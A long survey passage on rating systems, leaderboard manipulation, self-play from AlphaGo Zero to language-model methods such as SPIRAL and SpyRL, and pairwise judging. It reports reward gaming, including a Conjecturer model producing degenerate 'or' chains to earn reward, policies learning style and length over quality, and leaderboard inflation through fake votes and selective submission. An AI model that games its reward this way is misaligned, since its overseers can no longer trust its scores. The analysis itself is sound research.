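The paper also describes a real cycle among three Go programs, Zen and two versions of AlphaGo. One AlphaGo version used a network that evaluates positions, and the other used a network that suggests moves. The position-evaluating version beat the move-suggesting version in 70 percent of games, the move-suggesting version beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the position-evaluating version in 60 percent. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. An extended system, which gives each player two extra numbers to describe its style, predicted all three correctly.

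Any table of results splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part, and ratings can represent only the transitive part. It is found by averaging each player's lead over everyone in the pool, counting a lead of zero over itself. If A leads B by 200 points, B leads C by 200, and A leads C by only 100, the averages are 100 for A, 0 for B and −100 for C.

| Pairing | Actual lead | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
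|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| B over C | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| C over A | −100 | −200 | 100 |

The cyclic part is a pure game of rock-paper-scissors, even though the players have a clear order and the results show no cycle. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that many games are transitive but not additive, meaning that the better player usually wins but the gaps in strength between players can't simply be added together. In 2019, Balduzzi and colleagues extended the split into transitive and cyclic parts from finite tables to whole families of neural networks. They point out that self-play relies on the transitive part because it assumes that a player who beats its latest version also beats all the earlier ones, so training can go in circles when that assumption fails.

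The split depends on who is in the pool. If someone adds a second copy of B to the 70 percent cycle, A's average lead rises to about 37 points and C's falls to about −37, though no player's skill has changed. A's lead rises because A now has two opponents it usually beats. Companies that enter many similar models in a leaderboard could shift other models' ratings in the same way. Balduzzi and colleagues (2018) propose weighting the players so that extra copies make no difference.

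The size of the cyclic part may depend on skill. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. The proof uses bizarre players that identify themselves through their early moves and then win or lose by prior arrangement. Among sensible strategies, Czarnecki and colleagues expect cycles to be most common at middling skill and to shrink as play approaches its best, giving the game the shape of a spinning top, wide in the middle and narrow at both ends. They found this shape in simulated tournaments for games such as Connect Four and tic-tac-toe. But in Blotto, a game about dividing troops between battlefields, cycles kept growing with skill. As language models improve, their ratings should become more reliable if contests between them resemble Go and less reliable if they resemble Blotto.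 Nobody has yet shown which game they resemble.

Ratings predict results better than these examples suggest. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight sets of real results, including chess, tennis, Go and votes on language models, and rejected it for all eight. Elo still predicted the next result about as well as more complicated systems, and often better, because systems with more numbers per player need more matches to estimate them. But Tang and colleagues warn that Elo can rank players in the wrong order when some pairings are much more common than others, even in games without cycles.

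### Leaderboards for language models

The best-known leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, opened in 2023. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and reports each model's strength on an Elo-like scale. This is pairwise judging, since neither model acts on the other. A rating therefore measures how often visitors prefer a model's answers.

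Presentation affects those preferences. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a similar site that the French government runs. After accounting for which model wrote each answer and for other features of style, they found that answers with more varied vocabulary had 16.8 percent higher odds of winning per standard deviation, or about 27 Elo points. For bold text the figure was 11 percent, or about 18 points. Adjusting for style moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking, and one fell 48. These effects are not necessarily all bias, since a longer answer may be more complete, and the adjusted ranking agreed no better with outside tests of capability.

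Companies can also raise their ratings by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies do this with private versions, and that Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but they demonstrated the effect with their own models. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high through luck alone.

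Training on the leaderboard's own data also improves a model's results on similar prompts. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a benchmark of Arena-style prompts rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but the benefits on other tasks were limited.

The gaps at the top of the table are small enough for a few votes to matter. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) shows that removing a handful of votes can change which model ranks first. It also describes an attack in which a few hundred fake votes, among 1.7 million real ones, significantly changed the top of the ranking. A model with a real lead of 17 points over another wins only 52.4 percent of their matches, and about 1,700 votes comparing the two models directly are needed before that lead reaches twice its standard error.

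When models act as judges, their verdicts can form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4-Turbo compare answers from sets of three models. Its preferences were inconsistent on about 4 percent of prompts when the three models were far apart in quality and on 8.5 percent when they were close. For the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was over 20 percent in every case. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether such inconsistencies are just random errors around one true ranking, using several models' choices, and rejected that explanation.

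Averaging verdicts over many prompts hides most of the cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, from a leaderboard. Xu and colleagues found no cycles in the overall win rates of 20 models when GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair of answers in both orders, although the ranking still depended on which model the others were compared against. Averaging protects reward training less, because the reward for an answer comes from verdicts on a single prompt, where the cycles occur.

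### What a rising rating proves

If a model's rating rises against a frozen set of opponents by more than the margin of error, the model now beats them more often by whatever standard decides the matches. Such a rise can reveal progress that absolute grades miss. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on models that never changed. Visitors could vote that both answers were bad, which is an absolute grade, and for the same pair of models the share of these votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Yet among the votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed flat in 2024.

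Across the whole site, a typical model from August 2024 would have scored 78 percent against one from May 2023, a lead of about 220 Elo points. In both months, about 20 percent of votes were "both are bad", so anyone who relied on these absolute grades would have concluded that the models hadn't improved.

This is good evidence that comparisons are steadier than grades when people's standards rise, but it doesn't test whether people can tell good answers from bad. Chen and colleagues could also remove most of the drift from the absolute grades by using other unchanged models, judged in the same month, as a reference.

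A rising rating doesn't prove that a model would beat opponents outside the pool, or that it has improved at anything the matches don't test. If the rating comes only from matches against recent versions, the model may be no better than it was at the start. Direct matches against much older versions can rule that out, but this takes many games if the gap is large.

A rating can keep rising past human ability when rules decide the winner, as in Go, but a judge who sometimes guesses imposes a ceiling. If the judge guesses a fraction $g$ of the time and is otherwise right, even a perfect player loses half of the guesses, so its win rate can't exceed $1 - g/2$. The largest lead that direct matches can show is therefore

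$$400 \log_{10}\frac{2-g}{g}.$$

If a judge guesses 10 percent of the time, the measured Elo lead between two models can be up to about 511 points. If the judge guesses 80 percent of the time, the limit is about 70 points, and a true lead of 400 is measured as about 57. Rating gaps can exceed this limit when models are compared indirectly, through a chain of other models. Suppose that, before the judge who guesses 80 percent of the time, A beats B and B beats C, each 60 percent of the time. Elo then puts A about 140 points above C, but A would still win no more than 60 percent of direct matches against C before that judge.

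## Self-play in games with fixed rules

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, after training on human games and then on games against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves, learned only from games against itself, and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee (DeepMind, 2017). A more general program, AlphaZero, later learned chess and the Japanese game shogi in the same way.

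These programs are the best evidence for premise 3, that a learner can keep improving by competing against an opponent that also improves. But they played games whose rules determine the winner.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network. Given a board position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move and a value $v$ between −1 (a certain loss for the player about to move) and 1 (a certain win). Training repeats four steps.

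1. **Search.** Before each move, the program explores 1,600 possible continuations. At every position along the way it follows the move with the highest value of

$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N},$$

where $Q$ is the average value of the positions this move has led to so far, $P$ is the network's probability for the move, $N$ is how often the search has tried it, $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and $c$ is a constant. The second term shrinks as $N$ grows, so the search begins with moves the network favours and shifts towards moves that turn out well.

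2. **Play.** The program favours the moves that the search tried most often. It plays both sides until the game ends.

3. **Score.** The rules determine the winner. Every position in the game gets a label $z$, which is 1 if the player about to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.

4. **Update.** Training adjusts the network to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a,$$

where $p_a$ is the network's probability for move $a$ and $\pi_a$ is the share of the search that went to that move. (A further small term keeps the network's parameters from growing too large.)

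Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10 percent, but the search spends 40 percent of its tries on it. The update moves the network's probability towards 40 percent. If the network also valued the position at 0.2 and the player went on to win, the squared error is $(1-0.2)^2 = 0.64$, and the update raises the value. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

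AlphaGo Zero also tested each new network against the best one so far, and replaced the old network only if the new one won at least 55 percent of 400 games. AlphaZero dropped this test and always played with its latest network.

The 100–0 result came after three days of training and 4.9 million games. A larger network then trained for 40 days. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) gives this network an Elo rating of 5,185, against 3,739 for the version that beat Lee and 3,144 for an earlier one. It won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a stronger program that had learned partly from human games and was rated 4,858. The Elo formula predicts an 87 percent score from that difference in ratings, close to the actual result. In chess, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, then the leading chess program, and won 155 and lost 6.

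Nobody graded individual moves. Every move in a won game got the same label, whether it was poor or brilliant, and only the average over millions of games separated the two. But every final position could be graded by the rules. In Go, this means counting the points each side controls and adding 7.5 to White's total to compensate for Black moving first. The count is simple and gives an absolute grade, as a proof checker does, because it is equally correct whether the players are beginners or stronger than any human.

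### What self-play guarantees

Go also belongs to a class of games for which self-play has a mathematical justification. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player has a minimax strategy, which makes their worst possible average result as good as it can be. In rock-paper-scissors, the minimax strategy is to choose at random, with each option equally likely. A player who does this wins, loses and draws equally often on average, whatever the opponent does and even if the opponent knows the strategy.

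Self-play can find such strategies. Suppose that A and B play many rounds, that A wins an average of $u$ per round, and that B therefore loses $u$. Suppose also that neither could have averaged more than $\epsilon$ better by playing any one fixed strategy throughout. Write $V(a,b)$ for A's expected winnings when A plays $a$ and B plays $b$, and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ for the mixtures of strategies they actually played. Then

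$$\max_a V(a,\bar b) \le u + \epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_b V(\bar a, b) \ge u - \epsilon.$$

The second inequality means that A's mixture earns at least $u-\epsilon$ against any opponent. The first means that no strategy can guarantee A more than $u+\epsilon$, because none earns more than that against $\bar b$. So A's mixture is within $2\epsilon$ of the best possible guarantee, and $\epsilon$ can shrink towards zero as the players learn from their mistakes.

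This result covers the average of all the strategies played, which may be much better than the latest one. In rock-paper-scissors, two learners can cycle through the options forever while their average strategies approach playing each option a third of the time. The result also assumes that the players learn to avoid regret, which a large neural network may not. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, therefore limit the guarantee to certain types of two-player zero-sum games and to models with enough capacity and computing power.

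The proof fails outside zero-sum games because it uses the same $u$ for both players. If B's winnings are not A's losses, we can't infer A's worst outcome from B's failure to find a better strategy. With three players, even the strategy with the best worst case may guarantee a player nothing. If three people divide some money by majority vote, none of them can be sure of getting any, because the other two can agree to split it all.

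Self-play causes a different problem when the players share interests, because they can learn a convention that others don't follow. Two copies of a driving program that train together may both learn to keep left. They won't collide with each other, but they will be dangerous in a country where people keep right.

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, built the first superhuman programs for no-limit poker using a minimax approach. In a 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown explained that this approach failed in Diplomacy, a seven-player negotiation game in which a player has to understand the others and adapt to them. He compared using it there to joining a table where everyone speaks French and continuing to speak English. Even in poker, minimax play guarantees only that a player won't lose on average. An expert who spots a weak opponent's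 habits can win more money, at the risk of becoming exploitable in turn.

Brown also doubted that the success in Go would carry over to mathematics. In a zero-sum game where one model poses problems and another tries to solve them, the first could win by asking for the product of two 30-digit numbers. The guarantee would still apply to this game, but getting better at it wouldn't be the kind of progress people want.

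Self-play may still work without a guarantee. Liao and colleagues tested it on a game in which two players negotiate over books, hats and balls that each values differently. If one player gets items worth $X$ to them and the other gets items worth $Y$ to them, the first player's reward is $X + \lambda Y$. The game is cooperative when $\lambda$ is 1, partly competitive when it is 0, and zero-sum when it is −1. In each of ten rounds, they had two copies of GPT-3.5 play 500 games, then trained the model on the dialogues that scored above average.

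| Version of the game | Score with its own copy, before and after | Score with people, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Partly competitive | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |

In the zero-sum version, where the theory is strongest, the model learned to reach agreements with its own copy but did no better against GPT-4. This isn't a clean comparison, because so few zero-sum games gave positive scores that the researchers had to keep some zero-scoring ones for training. The gains in the other two versions were also mostly in basic competence. The model went from reaching a valid agreement with itself in 6.8 percent of games to doing so in over 90 percent, but Liao and colleagues found no sign that it had learned negotiating tactics. In practice, the results depended on whether the early games contained enough successes to learn from.

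### Rewarding wins or points

Even when a game has fixed scoring rules, developers have to choose which result to reward. AlphaGo Zero received the same reward for winning by half a point as for winning by 50. This seems to waste information, since the margin is better evidence of how well each side played.

In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) trained an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero to predict and maximize the margin of victory. They used a small 9-by-9 board, where the margin can be anything from −81 to 81 points before White's bonus. The program improved for a while and then stalled at about 1,500 Elo points below SAI, a program that they had trained on wins and losses. The ratings imply that it would win less than once in 5,000 games against SAI. A strong amateur also beat it 14 times in 15.

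Its losses suggest why. In balanced positions it often lost by trying to increase its lead when it could have settled for a narrow win. Taking such risks is rational for a player that maximizes its average margin. Suppose a safe move always wins by 1 point, and a risky one wins by 20 points 60 percent of the time and loses by 10 otherwise. The risky move has an average margin of $0.6 \times 20 - 0.4 \times 10 = 8$ points, so the margin program chooses it, even though it loses 40 percent of the games that the safe move would have won.

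The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The comparison included only one main training run for each program. SAI also wasn't a plain win-or-lose program, since it learned a curve relating its chance of winning to extra points. The margin program was trained to maximize points, but a new version replaced the old one only if it won more games, so the selection worked partly against the training. Score information isn't harmful in itself, since KataGo, a very strong Go program, uses the score as a secondary target. But the experiment suggests a risk in replacing any crude grade with a more detailed one, because the extra detail can reward something other than the goal.

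### How competing populations get stuck

Researchers who breed computer programs by mutation and selection studied competition as a training signal long before AlphaGo. In 1990 Danny Hillis evolved sorting networks, which put a list of numbers in order through a fixed series of comparisons, alongside a population of lists that were hard to sort. When a network was tested on a list, the network scored if it sorted the list correctly, and otherwise the list scored. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (Casas, 2015) credits Hillis with the first use of this method, called coevolution, but criticizes the lack of careful measurements.

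Later work showed how easily such an arms race stalls. It stalls because a candidate's objective fitness, which is how good it is at what the researchers want, can differ from its subjective fitness, which is how well it does against the opponents it meets. Richter (2018), in *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates*, studies this in a game simple enough to calculate both. A candidate's subjective fitness is the fraction of its opponents with a lower objective fitness. A candidate with an objective fitness of 60 that meets opponents at 10, 20, 30 and 40 has a subjective fitness of 1. A candidate at 90 that meets opponents at 50, 95, 96 and 97 has a subjective fitness of only 0.25, so selection would favour the worse candidate.

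In a real game, nobody can calculate objective fitness, because that would mean playing every possible opponent. *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* (Richter, 2018) suggests using a rating or an average over many rounds instead. It also warns that each generation can beat the one before without any lasting progress, which is the same problem that cycles cause for ratings.

In 1998, Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano evolved robots that chased other robots. The two populations took turns winning, with strategies that worked only until the other side adapted. According to Casas, this is usually called "mediocre objective stasis", meaning that scores keep rising and falling while neither population improves by any outside standard. A population can also overspecialize, learning to exploit its current opponents in ways that work against no others.

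A third failure, disengagement, happens when one side becomes so much stronger that it wins every match. All the members of a population then have the same score, which stops progress just as equal rewards do in GRPO. *Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021) demonstrates this with two populations of 25 strings, each string containing 100 binary digits. A string beats another if it contains more ones. When mutation favoured neither side, both populations reached the maximum of 100 ones. When mutation had a 75 percent chance of producing a one on one side and only 25 percent on the other, the stronger side got far ahead and both populations began to drift. Mutation alone would take them to about 75 and 25 ones.

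The best-known remedy is a hall of fame. Researchers save the best opponent from every generation and test new candidates against the whole collection, so a candidate can't succeed by beating only its latest rival. But the collection keeps growing, and Nolfi and Floreano suspected that candidates would increasingly train to beat old opponents at the expense of current ones. Another remedy is to include a few fixed opponents whose quality researchers know. This provides an outside standard but has the limits of a fixed test.

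To prevent disengagement, researchers can stop rewarding the stronger side for winning every match. One method, called reduced virulence, turns a candidate's win rate $x$ into the fitness

$$f(x) = \frac{2x}{v} - \frac{x^2}{v^2},$$

where $v$ is a setting between 0.5 and 1. At $v = 1$, a candidate that always wins has the highest fitness. At $v = 0.5$ the formula becomes $4x(1-x)$, which is highest for a candidate that wins half its matches. Apart from the factor of four, this is the variance of a win-or-lose result. The method therefore rewards opponents for giving the other side as much to learn from as possible, which is no longer pure competition. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge's own method instead handicaps whichever population is ahead.

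AlphaGo Zero avoided disengagement because the same network played both sides, so neither side could become much stronger than the other. But two copies of one network also misjudge the same positions.

### Superhuman programs with a blind spot

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. They kept KataGo fixed so that the attacker could look for its weaknesses. The attacker won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but human amateurs could beat the attacker.

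In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. The attacker's main strategy was to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surround the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. Human experts could learn the method and beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo, so the three form a cycle. This also shows that KataGo was far from a minimax strategy, which no opponent can beat on average. Its high rating was accurate for the opponents it normally played, but was not evidence of skill in every position.

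In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences against the attack: training on hand-built positions that show it, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring.

The rules of Go correctly scored a loss for KataGo every time its ring of stones was captured. But ordinary self-play had rarely produced such positions, so KataGo had few of these results to learn from.

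### Tasks and grades

In training, an opponent can supply tasks, by creating situations the learner has to deal with, or grades, by determining how good the learner's work is. In Go, opponents supply tasks, but the grades come from the rules. The argument that only competition can train AI past human judgment depends on opponents being able to supply grades when nothing else can, and results in Go are not evidence that they can.

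Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) stayed closest to AlphaZero in *SPIRAL*. They had a language model play three games against itself: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a three-card version of poker) and a simple trading game. The rules gave the winner 1 and the loser −1. Since one side may have a built-in advantage, such as moving first, Liu and colleagues compared each result with the average for that role in that game. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after about 200 training steps.

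Sutskever has called this kind of self-play too narrow, so the important test was whether training on the games improved other skills. Liu and colleagues measured this on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning, none of which appeared in training.

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 34.0% |
| Imitating a larger model's play in all three games | 39.7% |
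| Self-play in Kuhn poker only | 43.4% |
| Self-play in all three games | 44.5% |

Self-play improved the model more than imitation or training against a fixed opponent did. But Kuhn poker alone produced 9.4 points of the 10.5-point gain. A three-card game can't contain much that is useful for mathematics, so a plausible explanation is that the model learned to use reasoning it was already capable of. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, gained only 2.0 points. These games also can't provide ever-harder challenges, because tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker have known optimal strategies, and once the model plays them, further self-play teaches it nothing new.

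In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to make self-play work for theorem proving in Lean over long training runs. They started with 3,323 theorems and three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. One copy, the Solver, writes proofs, which Lean checks. For each theorem the Solver has not yet proved, a second copy, the Conjecturer, invents a simpler, related one as practice. The third, the Guide, scores these invented theorems for relevance and clarity.

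The Conjecturer's reward is the Guide's score multiplied by a measure of difficulty. If the Solver proves the problem in a fraction $s$ of its eight attempts, the difficulty is $1-s$, but it is zero if every attempt fails or if the problem is among the easiest 30 percent. A problem that the Solver proves once in eight attempts has a difficulty of 0.875. The Conjecturer gains when the Solver struggles but not when it fails completely, so the two are only partly opponents. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) describes the prover and conjecturer in a similar earlier system as cooperating.

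Bailey and colleagues estimated that their method would eventually solve 7 percent more theorems than ordinary reinforcement learning. It also solved almost 10 percent of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary training never solved, though with about twice as many attempts. After 200 rounds, their model had proved more of the theorems than a related model with 671 billion parameters. This comparison favors the smaller model, which had by then made 1,600 attempts at each theorem and trained on its successes, while the larger one made only four attempts at each.

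When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, the Conjecturer behaved much as Brown had predicted. Over 80 percent of its problems ended in long chains of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10 percent of the original theorems. These problems were hard enough to earn reward but taught the Solver little. However, the estimated final solve rate fell only from 67.1 to 65.5 percent, a drop not far above the 1.1-point uncertainty in such estimates. Even with a Conjecturer that was never trained, the method did better than ordinary reinforcement learning, although the Solver soon mastered the kinds of problems it produced. The method lost its whole advantage only when the Conjecturer had neither the Guide nor the unsolved theorems to work from.

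The practice problems therefore helped mainly because they led towards a goal, and competition between the Conjecturer and the Solver contributed a small part of the benefit. *CompassPlay* (2026) takes this further on the same 3,323 theorems. It rewards a practice problem when learning from it would change the Solver in nearly the same direction as learning from a verified proof of one of the original theorems. In both systems Lean checks the proofs, so a bad practice problem wastes time but can't cause an invalid proof to be accepted.

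Grading is harder for summaries and stories, which no mechanical check can score. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SpyRL, which is based on a party game. Five copies of a model each write a summary of the same report, but one copy, the spy, gets a version with 20 percent of the text missing. All five then read the summaries and vote on which copy is the spy. The system has a record of which copy is the spy, so it can give each voter an exact reward for being right.

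The writers' rewards depend on the votes. If the spy gets $m_s$ votes, one of the four other writers gets $m_i$, and those four average $\bar m$, the rewards are

$$r_{\text{spy}} = -\beta(m_s - \bar m), \qquad r_i = \frac{\beta}{4}(m_s - \bar m) - \lambda(m_i - \bar m),$$

where $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are positive constants. Suppose both are 1, the spy gets three votes, and two of the others get one each. Then $\bar m = 0.5$ and the spy's reward is −2.5. The two writers with one vote get 0.125 each and the two with none get 1.125 each, so the five rewards add up to zero.

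Wang and colleagues describe these rewards as verifiable and say that the method needs no outside judge, which is true for the voters but misleading for the writers. The system can check a vote against the spy's identity, but it has no way to check which of the other four wrote the best summary, and it penalizes any of them who attracts suspicion, fairly or not. The voters are therefore acting as judges, with the advantage over an ordinary judge that they can keep improving, because the exact rewards for finding the spy train them without human grades.

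| System | Source of the tasks | Source of the grades |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Moves by a copy of itself | Rules of Go |
| SPIRAL | Moves by a copy of itself | Rules of each game |
| Self-play in Lean | Original theorems and the Conjecturer | Lean |
| SpyRL voters | Summaries by the five players | Known identity of the spy |
| SpyRL writers | Existing documents and prompts | Votes by the five players |

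Only SpyRL's writing models depend on other models for their grades, so their results are the most relevant to the argument for competition. GPT-4o preferred the trained version of Qwen3-8B to the original in 75.4 percent of comparisons on summaries and 77.3 percent on creative writing. In a blind test of the smaller Qwen3-4B, ten doctoral students preferred the trained model's writing to the original's on 80 percent of prompts from one collection and 85 percent from another. In 100 games of each kind, players that got more votes tended to produce work that GPT-4o ranked lower in quality.

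Training with a conventional judge worked about as well as SpyRL. When Wang and colleagues trained a model with GPT-4o grading its writing against a list of criteria, SpyRL won 48.9 and 48.2 percent of comparisons with that model on the two collections. GPT-4o's grading added about $900 to the cost. The skills didn't always carry over to other tasks. Training on stories slightly improved summaries, but a model trained on the mathematical version of the game became worse at creative writing, winning only 40.9 percent of comparisons with the original model.

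People could grade all of this work, so it doesn't show what would happen on tasks beyond human ability. On such tasks, the method has a limit that better voters wouldn't remove. Finding the spy tests whether a writer had all the information. That is a good substitute for judging quality only while the worst summaries are the ones that leave things out. A summary can include every fact in a report and still miss why the facts matter, and a voter looking for the player with missing pages would have no reason to suspect its writer.

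## Ranking outputs against each other when no rules decide the winner

When no mechanical check can grade a travel plan or a research report, a judge can score each output alone or compare it with another. Many recent training methods for language models have switched from scores to comparisons, on the theory that a judge who can no longer grade outputs can still rank them. This is partly right, because comparing outputs removes some of a judge's errors and so can reveal small differences that separate scores would hide. But other errors remain, and repeating the comparison only makes them more consistent.

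### Errors that cancel

Suppose a judge gives output $i$ the score

$$s_i = q_i + c + e_i,$$

where $q_i$ is its true quality, $c$ is an error that affects everything the judge looks at on that occasion (a strict mood, say), and $e_i$ is an error specific to that output. When the judge looks at A and B together, both scores contain the same $c$, so it disappears from the difference:

$$s_A - s_B = (q_A - q_B) + (e_A - e_B).$$

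If the judge scores A and B on separate occasions, $c$ takes a different value each time and stays in the difference.

Suppose A is better by 1 point, $c$ has a standard deviation of 2, and each $e$ has a standard deviation of 1. With separate scores, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 2^2 + 2 \times 1^2} \approx 3.2$. If the errors follow a normal distribution, A gets the higher score about 62 percent of the time. When the judge sees both outputs together, the standard deviation falls to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$ and A wins about 76 percent of the time, even though the judge understands each output no better.

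Subtracting the group's average score, as GRPO does, provides some of this benefit without comparisons because it removes any error that all the scores share, such as a misreading of the prompt. Comparing outputs side by side helps further only with errors that vary from one grading to the next.

Economists worked out the same logic for pay. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981), Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen considered a firm that pays $W_1$ to the better of two workers and $W_2$ to the other. Each worker's output depends on effort and luck. If the workers are equally able, each one adds effort until the cost of a little more equals

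$$(W_1 - W_2)\, g(0),$$

where $g$ is the probability density of the difference in their luck, so $g(0)$ measures how often a little more effort would decide the contest. When luck varies twice as much, $g(0)$ halves, and the firm has to double the gap between the prizes to get the same effort. Lazear and Rosen showed that a tournament can motivate workers who don't mind risk as well as paying them for each unit of output. It has an advantage when ranking workers is cheaper than measuring what they produce. It also protects workers from bad luck that hits both of them, such as a poor season.

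In Bengt Holmström's model in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), comparing workers is useful only because one worker's results carry information about the conditions the other faced. Competition has no value in itself, and if the workers' luck is unrelated, comparing them just adds one worker's luck to the other's pay. Likewise, if $c$ is always zero, comparing two outputs is only as accurate as subtracting their separate scores.

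### Errors that remain

Judges also respond to style, and two outputs rarely have the same style. Suppose that a judge comparing A with B perceives

$$D = \Delta q + w\,\Delta s + \varepsilon,$$

where $\Delta q$ is A's lead in quality, $\Delta s$ is its lead in style, $w$ is the weight the judge gives to style, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The judge picks A when $D$ is positive.

Suppose A is better by 1 unit of quality, but B's style is more appealing by 2 units, so that $\Delta s = -2$. If $w$ is 0.8, the average perceived difference is $1 - 0.8 \times 2 = -0.6$, and the judge tends to prefer the worse output. With noise of standard deviation 1, A wins 27 percent of single comparisons. If the judge repeats the comparison and the majority decides, A wins 13 percent of the time with five votes and less than 1 percent with 25, because A can win only through noise and extra votes reduce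 the effect of noise.

Comparing two outputs can reveal a difference in quality that the judge perceives only faintly, but it fails when the judge can't perceive the difference at all or when style outweighs it. Training makes the problem with style worse. With $w = 0.8$, a unit of style adds 80 percent as much reward as a unit of quality, so if style is much easier to learn, the policy will mostly learn style.

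In *Elo-Evolve*, Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,086 pieces of creative writing that experts had graded from 1 to 5. The language model Qwen3-14B scored each piece five times and also compared pieces in pairs. Its scores barely tracked the experts' grades, rising by only 0.028 on average for each extra point from the experts. Zhao and colleagues calculated that ranking by these scores was 4.5 times as noisy as comparing pieces directly.

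The improvement looks smaller when measured by correct verdicts. When two pieces were one point apart, direct comparison picked the better one 55 percent of the time, while the calculated noise implies about 51 percent for separate scores. When the pieces were four points apart, the widest possible gap, direct comparison was still right only 56 percent of the time. That figure is uncertain because there were only 53 such pairs, but this judge often failed to pick the best writing over the worst.

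Length is the best-known style bias. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a model that judges its own answers in pairs. Without a correction for length, the model's summaries soon averaged more than 1,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with about 600 with the correction. The correction ignores pairs whose lengths differ by more than about 20 percent and gives a larger reward when the shorter answer wins. The model also came to prefer whichever answer it saw second. The full method corrects for this by swapping the order in half of the comparisons, but both corrections required someone to notice the bias first.

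### Preference learning as a game

Even unbiased comparisons may not fit any single set of rewards. Suppose that, for some prompt, people prefer answer A to B 90 percent of the time, B to C 60 percent of the time, and C to A 60 percent of the time. A has the highest average win rate, so it gets the highest Bradley–Terry rating. A model trained to maximize that rating would always give A, even though most people prefer C to A.

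Rémi Munos, Michal Valko and colleagues proposed a different goal in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They treat preference learning as a game in which two policies answer the same prompt and the judge picks the winner. Write $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ for the probability that an answer from policy $\pi$ beats one from policy $\pi'$. The goal is the policy with the best worst-case win rate:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

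The game is zero-sum and both players choose from the same set of policies, so the best worst case is exactly one half. No other policy can beat $\pi^*$ more than half the time. In the example, $\pi^*$ gives C two-thirds of the time and A and B one-sixth each. Its win rate against a policy that always answers A is

$$\tfrac{1}{6} \times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{6} \times 0.1 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.6 = 0.5,$$

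and it also wins half the time against B and against C. This is the reason for using a Nash solution when preferences form a cycle: every single answer loses to some other answer, but a mixture can still hold its own against all of them. If one answer does beat every other, the Nash solution always gives that answer.

In practice, Munos and colleagues also penalize each policy for moving far from a reference model $\mu$, which is usually the model before this training. The quantity the two players compete over becomes

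$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \mu),$$

where KL measures how much two policies' probabilities differ and $\tau$ sets the size of the penalty.

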